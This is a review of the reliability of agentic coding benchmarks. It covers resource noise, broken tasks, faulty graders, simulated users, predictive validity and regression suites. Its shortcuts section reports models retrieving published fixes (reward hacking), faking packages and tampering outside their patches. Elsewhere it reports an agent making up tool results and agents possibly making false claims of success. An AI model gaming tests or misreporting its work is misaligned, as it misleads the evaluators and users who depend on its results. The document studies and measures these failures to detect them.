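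When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, its scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and machine errors caused up to 6% of tasks to fail. The benchmark recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed that amount but shut down any container that exceeded it, even briefly, whereas the service behind the leaderboard allows short bursts above it.

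Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* gives these results for the two extremes and the turning point between them:

| Resource limit | Machine errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
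| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, which could be chance |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. They hardly raised the score, because most of the agents that crashed were not heading for a correct solution. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while machine errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra resources were making the tasks easier. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of Python packages. With a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any code. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

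The six-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between good coding harnesses, but it is between two extreme settings. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten trials each. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their machines. Machine resources alone are unlikely to explain the 21.8-point range that Gorinova and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.6 on a Terminal-Bench leaderboard.

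Running both harnesses on identical machines removes most of this problem, but maybe not all of it, because a harness that runs several subagents or test programs at once needs more memory than one that runs a single command at a time. Anthropic used only one harness, so its experiment can't show how large that effect is.

### Tasks

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for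 behavior that wasn't in the task description. For example, the tests for one task import a function called get_annotation, but the description doesn't contain that name, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, but it amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If agents need inside knowledge to pass those 82, the highest score possible without it is 83.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed over 90% of the tasks in Liu and Han's main comparison, so it probably remembered or guessed some of what the faulty tests require. OpenAI saw signs of this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a feature from a later version of Django.

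OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

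Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired the benchmark for Scale AI and Reflection AI, a company that develops AI models. They used AI agents to look for faults, and 23 engineers then spent 404 hours checking what the agents had flagged. The new version keeps 642 tasks:

| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instructions don't mention | 119 | 22 |
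| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading software or container decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The repaired and removed tasks make up 66% of the original set, but the share that gave wrong results was probably lower. Most of the 228 repairs to grading changed only which tests the grader runs or how it reads their output, and these changes may not have affected any agent's result. Without those repairs and the "other" row, 231 tasks remain, or 32% of the original set, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

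If a test checked for reasonable behavior that the instructions left out, the engineers added the behavior to the instructions without saying how to program it. For example, one task asks the agent to list the applications installed on a Mac, using the folder name when it can't read an application's name. The tests expected "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", so the new instructions say to drop the ending. If the test itself was at fault, the engineers usually removed the task, and they never changed a test to match the instructions.

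A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then tried to solve each task from the new instructions alone. The team kept the new wording only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This checks whether the instructions are complete, which a reference solution does not.

Most of the faults made correct work fail, so repairing them raised scores. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code now solves 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the eleven systems tested, Claude Haiku 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent, solves 87.2%. The leading systems score too close to 100% for the full set of tasks to rank them.

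Dan and colleagues therefore also report results on 51 hard tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. Claude Sonnet 5 is eighth on the full set but tied for fourth on the hard tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 94.9% of the full set but only 58.8% of the hard tasks. The team ranks the systems only on the new version, so readers can't tell how much the repairs changed the ranking.

### Harnesses on the repaired tasks

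Dan and colleagues also ran three models with openly available weights in three harnesses, with one trial per task. These are the percentages of the 642 tasks solved, with the number of hard tasks solved in brackets:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 (43) | 96.6 (44) | 96.4 (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 (45) | 96.0 (41) | 97.7 (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9 (29) | 84.1 (21) | 91.6 (32) |

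For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scores differ by less than 2 points between harnesses, but these models fail so few tasks that a better harness could hardly help. Inkling has more room to improve, and its score was 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode (95% interval 4.7 to 10.2). Across all nine combinations of model and harness, the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in results, the model 2.7%, and differences between tasks 32%.

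The number of tokens used per solved task differed more. Kimi K3 used half as many in Pi as in mini-SWE-agent, although GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every harness.

Even after the repairs, a fault in the setup affected some harnesses more than others. Pi and OpenCode supplied a different version of Node, which runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt part of the project with the harness's version and the grader then crashed. Kimi K3 lost five trials this way in Pi and two in OpenCode. If all seven would otherwise have passed, the crashes account for 0.5 points of the 1.7-point gap between the two harnesses. That gap was the only statistically significant one among the six comparisons for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

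### Graders

A grader has to find the agent's answer before it can check it, and a poor method can reject most of the correct ones. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, ran LAMBDA, an agent system for data analysis, on 153 questions that each have a single number as the answer. A person read every transcript and judged 72 of the answers correct, or 47%. Zheng and Hsu also graded the same output automatically in three ways:

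| How the grader found the answer | Correct answers accepted, of 72 | Resulting pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Took the last number in the output | 19 | 12% |
| Looked for numbers in the passage that best matched the question | 62 | 41% |
| Did the same, then had GPT-4o-mini read the full output of rejected answers | 70 | 46% |

None of the three graders accepted any of the 81 wrong answers, so they differed only in how many correct answers they missed. LAMBDA tends to end its replies with numbered suggestions for further work, so the last number is often not the answer. A harness that made the same model end with a single number would have scored far higher under the simplest grader, even if the analysis were no better. Zheng and colleagues' test of adapters for OpenClaw is a similar case.

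Zheng and Hsu made grading easier by asking LAMBDA for a single number whenever its answer was unclear. Without those requests, even the most lenient grader would have accepted only 25 of the 72 answers. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, because the study covers one agent system and the person who labeled the answers could see some of the automatic grades.

A grader can also check for the wrong thing. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested agents on simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops. The benchmark's reference answers only describe the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so a grader that uses them can't check whether the reported temperature is right. Gurram replaced them with a program that checks which tools the agent called, what inputs it gave them, what changed as a result, and whether the values in its answer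 came from the right calls.

To measure how much damage one mistake does, Gurram replaced an input in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. The study compared 1,085 pairs of trials, each with the same model and task, with and without the mistake. The table shows what each grader made of that mistake, along with the accuracy it gave Gemini 2.0 Flash in ordinary trials:

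| Grader | Accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash | Change in error rate from one wrong input, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for words from the reference | 63.4% | −3.2 (−6.0 to −0.4) |
| Majority of three language models | 29.4% | +2.5 (−0.2 to +5.6) |
| Check of calls, inputs, changes and values | 5.6% | +22.0 (+18.4 to +25.5) |

A researcher using the word search would have concluded that the mistake slightly helped. An answer about the wrong city can still pass if it contains enough words from the reference.

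The harness's main fault was also not apparent from Gemini's 63.4%, and a team that relied on the word search could have missed it. The harness let a model request a tool and give its final answer in the same reply, then ended the trial without running the tool. Gemini ran no tool in 94% of its ordinary trials and often made up the result. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of its trials in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

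Three people labeled 100 of the trials and agreed closely with one another (kappa of 0.88), but they had judged the answers against the same poor references. Their labels differed from those of Gurram's program on 18 trials. The tool records supported the program on 16 of these and were unclear on the other two. Caban had cited an earlier version of the study as an example of strong human agreement.

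The stored answer keys were also unreliable, since their call sequences contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks. Gurram's models are old and the tools are simulated, so the 22-point effect may not apply to current agents.

### Simulated users

Tests of customer-service agents usually have a language model play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

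The simulators were easier to deal with than people because they gave more details at once, were more polite and complained less when something went wrong. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's. Telling a simulator to behave more like a person made some of these traits more realistic but made it less like people overall.

The 14-point gap is larger than most gaps between mature harnesses, but Zhou and colleagues used the same agent throughout their main comparison. Simulators can still rank agents correctly if they raise every agent's score equally. They may not raise scores equally, since a harness that helps the model ask for missing information would gain little when the simulated customer provides everything at the start. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers made a simulator give one agent more favorable feedback.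 This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four existing test suites for simulators detected it.

Scores also depend on which model simulates the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the same agent succeeded on 67.0% of τ-bench's retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also had people attempt 18 of the tasks, chosen so that simulated success rates ranged evenly from 0 to 100%.

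On tasks where the agent never succeeded with a simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with a simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with those people. Some of the difference between simulated and human rates would be expected even if people and simulators behaved alike, because the team measured each task's simulated rate in only five trials. Rates that were unusually low or high by chance would tend to move back towards the average in new trials.

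A test with a single kind of simulated customer also can't show how an agent's success rate differs among real customers. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

People's verdicts can be misleading too. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the customers judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the trials that τ-bench had marked as failures. Some of those agents may have found a valid solution that the grader didn't expect. But customers can't check the company's database, so they may believe a false claim of success. *GAUGE* (2026) found that satisfaction ratings were a poor guide to which agents had completed their tasks, and that both people and models could be misled.

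### Shortcuts and closed networks

An agent can also pass a test without doing the intended work, most often by finding a published solution. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its older test records in 2025 and found that successful shortcuts were fairly rare and attempts much more common. The most successful shortcuts it found on SWE-bench Verified were by OpenAI's o4-mini, on 5 of 498 tasks.

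More recent models have taken shortcuts far more often. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, used a model to review 731 SWE-Bench Pro trials by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful trials as having retrieved the fix. When Cursor blocked access to the solutions, Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The rate for Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the rate for the older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than a percentage point.

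The share of copied solutions overstates how much copying raises the score, because a model can often fix the bug without help. Opus 4.8 copied about 400 solutions but lost only about 100 passes when it could no longer copy. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the solution in 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still solved 237 of those with GitHub blocked.

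Shortcuts can still change rankings. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the benchmark that covers several programming languages. Blocking the solutions moves Opus 4.6 at maximum effort from fifteenth to eighth and Composer 2.5 from ninth to last. A harness with better web tools could gain an unfair lead in the same way.

How often agents take shortcuts also depends on the setup. With open internet access, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its trials on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Jain found that attempts became more common when the prompt told the agent to work without stopping.

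Evaluators usually look for shortcuts by having models read the transcripts. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using several reviewing models, giving them the intended solution and examples of what to flag, and having people check the results. CAISI began with models that flagged too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but will never see the cases the models miss. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard now requires a transcript for every successful trial, and Terminal-Bench scores any trial that relied on a shortcut as zero.

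Dan and colleagues also apply each agent's patch to a clean copy of the project and grade it there. This exposed several trials that had passed only because the agent had tampered with something outside its patch.

Blocking internet access prevents most copying, but it also removes a tool programmers use every day. CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software, which is usually legitimate. It now runs its coding tests fully offline, but lets agents in security tests install packages and visit approved sites. Cursor blocks everything except approved package sources. Dan and colleagues let agents contact only the model, and found that some agents faked missing packages.

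Private tasks avoid much of this conflict, because an agent can't look up a fix that nobody has published. In a talk (AI Engineer, *Recursive Model Improvement*, 2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor gives this as a reason for building CursorBench mostly from the company's own code. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks for the faults that OpenAI and Dan et al. found in public ones. A team choosing a harness for its own use doesn't need outsiders to trust the result, so it can test on its own unpublished code and leave the network open.

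## Do offline scores predict results with real users?

A team can repair its tasks, check its graders and test on private code, and still not know whether a higher offline score means better results for users. It also needs evidence of predictive validity, which means that when a change to the agent moves the offline score, the online result tends to move the same way. Schultzberg (2026) points out in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that the usual check, whether a grader agrees with people about individual outputs, does not establish predictive validity.

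### Pairs of changes

To measure predictive validity, a company needs past releases that went through both an offline test and an A/B test. Each release gives one pair of numbers, the offline change and the online change. These six releases are invented:

| Release | Change in offline pass rate (points) | Change in share of code kept (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −8 | −1.2 |
| B | −1 | +0.3 |
| C | 0 | −0.2 |
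| D | +1 | +0.1 |
| E | +2 | −0.3 |
| F | +9 | +1.3 |

Across all six, the correlation is 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be no straight-line relationship. Nearly all of it comes from A and F. Among B, C, D and E, the correlation is −0.70, meaning that higher offline scores tended to go with worse online results. If chance had made B's online result −0.3 instead of +0.3, the correlation among those four would be +0.20, while the correlation across all six would only move to 0.96. A company that releases only small improvements will have pairs like the middle four, and its correlation will be unstable even if its offline test is good.

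More pairs of ranks give a more precise estimate of the correlation. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), which proposes scoring agent tests by how well they predict later results, calculates that 80 pairs are enough to tell a correlation of 0.85 from one of 0.95. Few companies have run that many comparable A/B tests on one agent.

Measurement error causes a separate problem, because it pulls the observed correlation towards zero however many pairs there are. In Schultzberg's example, a company keeps a log of changes to a customer-support agent. The true effects of those changes have a standard deviation of 2 points offline and 0.3 points online, and the measurement errors have standard deviations of 1 and 0.3 points. The share of the observed variance that is real is then:

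offline: 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

online: 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.5

If the true squared correlation is 0.6, the company will measure 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24 and could wrongly conclude that its offline test is nearly useless. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the error variances. This works if the company has recorded those variances and the offline and online errors are unrelated.

### How users rated OpenHands

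*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* compares benchmark results with ratings from people who used OpenHands for their own programming. The agent asked for a rating of one to five stars each time it finished a piece of work. The study covers over 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users, but users rated only about 5% of sessions. The researchers therefore trained a model to predict the missing ratings from signs such as the user's tone and whether the agent uploaded its code. The predictions correlated only 0.29 with real ratings, but combining the two narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40%.

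The researchers changed the model twice and the harness twice. Satisfaction rose by 5 to 6% when Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7, and fell by 7 to 8% when GPT-5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4. Showing users the agent's plan raised satisfaction by about 3%. The other harness change, summarising the history after 80 steps instead of 120, had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that the harness matters less to users than the model, but the interval for the summarising change runs from −1.6% to +13.2%, so that change could have affected satisfaction more than either model change.

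They then set the two model changes against seven benchmarks, matching each benchmark to users' tasks of the same kind. A positive number means that the newer model did better:

| Kind of task | Ratings, Sonnet 3.7 to 4 | Benchmark, Sonnet 3.7 to 4 | Ratings, Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | Benchmark, Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | +24.2% | +22.8% | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Fixing failed automated checks | +20.0% | −4.4% | +24.1% | +28.9% |
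| Fixing reported bugs | +15.7% | +12.4% | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described bugs | +14.1% | +9.7% | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research | +11.6% | 0.0% | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative work | +4.1% | +2.3% | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing code from scratch | +0.6% | −5.5% | −17.9% | +19.0% |

The paper reports a correlation of 0.66 for the first change of model and −0.11 for the second. The second figure is doubtful because the paper's table gives −0.18 instead, and recalculating it from the table's rows gives +0.30, or −0.35 without the row on failed automated checks. Recalculating the first figure gives 0.63, which is closer to the reported value, but with only seven pairs, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.9.

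These correlations also show only whether ratings improved most on the kinds of task where benchmarks improved most. Before a release, a company needs to know whether users will prefer the new model overall, and the study has just two comparisons of that kind. Claude Sonnet 4 beat its predecessor on four of the seven benchmarks, and users preferred it. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven, but users liked it less, which is a firmer result than either correlation.

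It is unclear why users liked GPT-5 less than Claude. A language model used to label the rated conversations flagged misunderstandings in 18% of those with GPT-5 and 28% of those with Claude, and unfinished work in 35% and 46%. But users also sent GPT-5 about 30% fewer messages, which left them fewer chances to complain. The agent uploaded code in 45% of conversations with GPT-5 and 61% of those with Claude, so the researchers suspect that people gave up on GPT-5 sooner.

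Benchmarks usually give the agent a whole task at once, but many users don't work that way. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions from JetBrains' programming tools. In the third of sessions that had at least three user messages, people also made plans, asked questions about the code, and reviewed and reorganised it, switching between these activities. In a pilot on 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, having the agent solve each task in several steps roughly doubled the cost without a stable change in the success rate. An offline test could therefore get the pass rate about right and still badly underestimate the cost.

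### Twenty candidates for GitHub Copilot

Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, had more releases to compare. Their model suggests a programmer's next edit during typing, a much shorter job than an agent's, so the results may not carry over to long tasks. The teams completed A/B tests of 20 candidates, ten in each of two phases of development. They compared five offline benchmarks with what users did. These are some of the rank correlations, which measure whether candidates come in the same order on both measures:

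| Offline measure | Online measure | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on replayed editing sessions | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Score on replayed editing sessions | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Pass rate on filling in missing code | Accepted text still there after 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| How often the model suggests nothing | Accepted text still there after 5 minutes | 0.28 | −0.19 |
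| Predicted acceptances divided by predicted rejections | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Predicted acceptances divided by predicted rejections | Accepted text still there after 5 minutes | 0.10 | −0.24 |

None of the correlations is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The most promising measure looks to be predicted acceptances and rejections, which a language model produces by judging each new suggestion in a recorded situation, given how the user reacted to an earlier suggestion there. Candidates that did well on this measure had fewer dismissals in both phases, although the interval for the second phase runs from −0.92 to +0.34. The measure did not consistently predict how much text users kept.

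Scores on the replayed sessions seem to favor models that make more suggestions. Higher scores correlated with more suggestions shown and more dismissed, but hardly at all with more accepted. A team that picked its model by this score alone might have chosen one that interrupts people more.

The low correlations don't prove the benchmarks are useless, because they cover only a narrow range of fairly good models, like releases B to E in the invented table. The teams had already used offline tests to choose which candidates to try on users. They also stopped four further A/B tests early, mostly after clear regressions, and left those candidates out.

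The software around the model also changed the online results in ways that the model's offline scores can't capture. Without changing the final model, the teams stopped the editor from showing an ignored suggestion again in another form. Dismissals fell by 22%, while the number of accepted suggestions did not change significantly.

### A prediction rule fixed in advance

A correlation worked out afterwards can flatter an offline test, because researchers can choose the measures that happened to fit. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, avoided part of this problem at Meta by fixing their prediction rule before the experiments they tested it on. The rule applies to a conversational assistant and works in three steps:

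1. Each candidate assistant responds to the same 4,832 recorded conversations.
2. A classifier estimates how likely the user would be to start another session within six hours.
3. A formula with four inputs converts the difference from the current assistant into a predicted change in engagement. One input is the classifier's score, and another is whether the candidate's model belongs to a higher, lower or equal capability tier.

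The rule makes no prediction when its margin of error includes zero. The whole study covers 489 comparisons from 27 experiments, and the best test is the last batch, with 113 comparisons from eight experiments. The rule predicted a rise or fall in 75 of them, and 58 of those predictions matched a significant online effect. There were 68 significant effects in all. The researchers combine these counts in a measure called F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed effects:

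F1 = 2 × 58 / (75 + 68) = 81.1%

The classifier's score alone reached 34.3% and predicted the wrong direction 31 times. The full rule never predicted the wrong direction, since its other 17 predictions were for changes that had no significant online effect. On another set of 157 comparisons, the team's method reached 72.4%, compared with 46.7% for the best of five other offline evaluators in use there.

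Most of the rule's advantage over the classifier comes from knowing the model's tier. When the two assistants' models came from different tiers, the full rule reached 97.1% and the classifier 3.0%. When the tiers were equal, the figures were 66.7% and 63.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. A harness change normally keeps the same model, so 66.7% is the better guide to how well such a rule would work on harness changes.

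Li and colleagues chose how to divide the results by tier after seeing them, and they withhold the formula's coefficients, so outsiders can't check the rule on other data. Its target is also a questionable measure of quality, since someone may come back within six hours because the first answer was wrong. The team uses the rule to choose which candidates to A/B test, and bases the launch decision on the test results.

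### Would anyone merge the code?

Asking a project's maintainers whether they would merge a change, meaning add it to the project's code, measures the code's quality more directly than engagement or ratings do. METR did this in March 2026 with four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by agents, without being told who had written them. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

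The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each agent's approval rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, approval was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

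Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem. Agents with similar benchmark scores can differ in these ways. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality. METR's earlier *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) studied 18 larger tasks and also found that agents often wrote working code that needed further changes before anyone could use it.

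The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise a change after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share of unusable changes may well be lower today.

Outside experiments, maintainers also turn down agents' work. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 proposed fixes on GitHub that each involved at least one of five coding agents. Maintainers merged many of them, but a substantial share remained open or were closed without being merged, often because tests failed or the fix was incomplete.

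In June 2026, a US export control directive made a larger study of merging possible by cutting off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of changes merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Five ordinary model upgrades changed that share by an average of −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

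The title claims more than this evidence can support, because developers who upgraded were already getting about 95% of their changes merged, which left the merge rate almost no room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the author did the merging in 95% of cases, and 90% of the changes had no approval from anyone else. Merging in these projects mostly means that a developer accepted the agent's work, often within half an hour, which is a much weaker standard than METR's maintainers applied. Developers may also give a stronger model harder work, which could hide an improvement. Hua found no significant rise in the number of changes merged per week either, but that interval, from −4.9% to +10.2%, includes gains large enough to be worthwhile.

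### What an offline score can be used for

The best-supported use of offline scores is to rule out bad variants. While building the Copilot model, the Microsoft teams noticed in their own use that it sometimes put new code in the wrong place. Neither their benchmarks nor their A/B tests had caught this. They wrote a test of 19 cases covering this and other known faults, and used it to discard weak versions before running anything slower. Among the nine scored versions that reached users in the second phase, the number of cases passed had almost no correlation with how much text people kept. This doesn't count against the test, because it was meant to stop particular faults, and the versions with the most of them never reached users.

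A company that screens changes with an offline test never learns how the rejected ones would have done with real users. Schultzberg recommends sending a random share of the changes that pass the offline test to an A/B test anyway, and some of the rejected ones if necessary. Otherwise, the company stops collecting new pairs of offline and A/B test results, and won't notice if its offline test gradually stops predicting how changes do with real users.

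Ranking close variants is less reliable. In Meta's equal-tier comparisons, 25 of the rule's 42 predictions matched a significant online effect, 17 concerned changes with no significant effect, and none had the wrong direction. The rule is good enough to decide which variants to test first, but a team that released or dropped variants on its predictions alone would often act on differences that an A/B test could not confirm.

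Forecasting the size of an online effect is harder still, even with a good offline test. In Schultzberg's example, the average past change gained 0.5 points offline and 0.05 online. With a true squared correlation of 0.6, the predicted online effect of a change that gains x points offline is:

predicted online effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. A change that gains 1 point offline should gain about 0.1 points online, but anything from −0.3 to +0.5 is plausible, and there is a 33% chance that the change fails to help or does harm. If the company accepts a 5% risk of a wrong decision, it can release a change without an A/B test only if the offline gain is at least 3.8 points, and drop one only if the loss is at least 3.9. About 90% of its changes would fall between these thresholds and still need a test.

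Real data can be less favorable than the example. Schultzberg tried the method on 183 changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of A/B tests run by a media site. The offline scores and the online results were both precise, but they were only weakly related, and the rule sent all 183 changes to an A/B test.

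## Can teams catch and repair regressions in an agent?

An offline score may show that an agent has stopped doing something it used to do, even if the score can't predict how users will respond to an improvement. To repair such a regression, a team has to notice it, trace it to a change and correct that change. This is harder with agents than with ordinary software because the same request can fail today and pass tomorrow with nothing changed, and the cause of a regression may be in the harness, the model or the servers that run the model.

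### Capability suites and regression suites

Anthropic recommends keeping two sets of tasks, or suites. A capability suite contains tasks that the agent mostly fails, so the score has room to rise as the agent improves. A regression suite contains tasks that the agent already handles. Its pass rate should be close to 100%, and a drop suggests that something broke. Once the agent reliably passes a capability task, the team can move that task to the regression suite, but then needs a harder one to replace it.

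A new team can start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from bug reports and support requests, since early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. As the agent matures, the team needs more tasks because changes have smaller effects that are harder to detect.

The high pass rate makes a regression suite useful as an alarm. Suppose a team runs each task three times after every change and investigates any task that fails at least twice. A task that normally passes 99% of the time fails at least twice by chance about 3 times in 10,000, so a suite of 50 such tasks raises a false alarm after about 1.5% of changes. If the tasks normally pass only 70% of the time, each has a 22% chance of failing at least twice, so the team would have to investigate about 11 of the 50 after every change, even a harmless one.

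Teams can also promote tasks too early. An agent with an 80% chance of passing a task will pass it five times in a row about a third of the time, so five passes don't show that the task is ready to promote.

A single failed task is weak evidence of a regression, but the total score can hide a fault that affects only a few tasks. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on choosing which regression tests to run, follows Ma and colleagues' earlier compromise of grouping related tasks and watching each group. If an agent loses the ability to process refunds, the failure will show up in the refund group well before it shows up in the total.

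*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed suite whenever the model version or the prompt templates change. For an agent, teams should also rerun the suite for every release of the harness.

A lower score on whole tasks gives little clue to the cause. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a post on Google's developer blog, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend adding small checks of single actions. One passes only if the agent searches the web instead of guessing when asked about the weather in Mountain View. Such a check could reject an agent that found another good method, so they reserve strict checks for simple tasks with one sensible approach. They also advise against blocking a code change because of one failed run, and prefer to track pass rates across batches of runs.

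### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the models themselves:

| Change | In force | Intended benefit | Models affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Return to high effort |
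| Removal of old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper return to old sessions | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Bug fix |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordy output | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Removal of the instruction |

Anthropic's internal tests caught the loss of quality from the first change, which lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 there in February with high effort as the default, and some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic judged the loss worth accepting, but many users disagreed. It first tried to make the setting easier to find, with notices at startup and a selector, but most people kept the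 default, so it restored high effort. A larger test suite would not have shown how much quality people were willing to trade for speed.

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history so the model can see why it made each edit. After an hour without activity, the cached prompt has expired and all of it has to be processed again at full price. Anthropic meant to drop the old reasoning once, when the user returned, and then go back to keeping everything. Instead, the harness dropped it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the harness dropped even the current turn's reasoning.

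The agent kept working without a record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the cache from working. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

This change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

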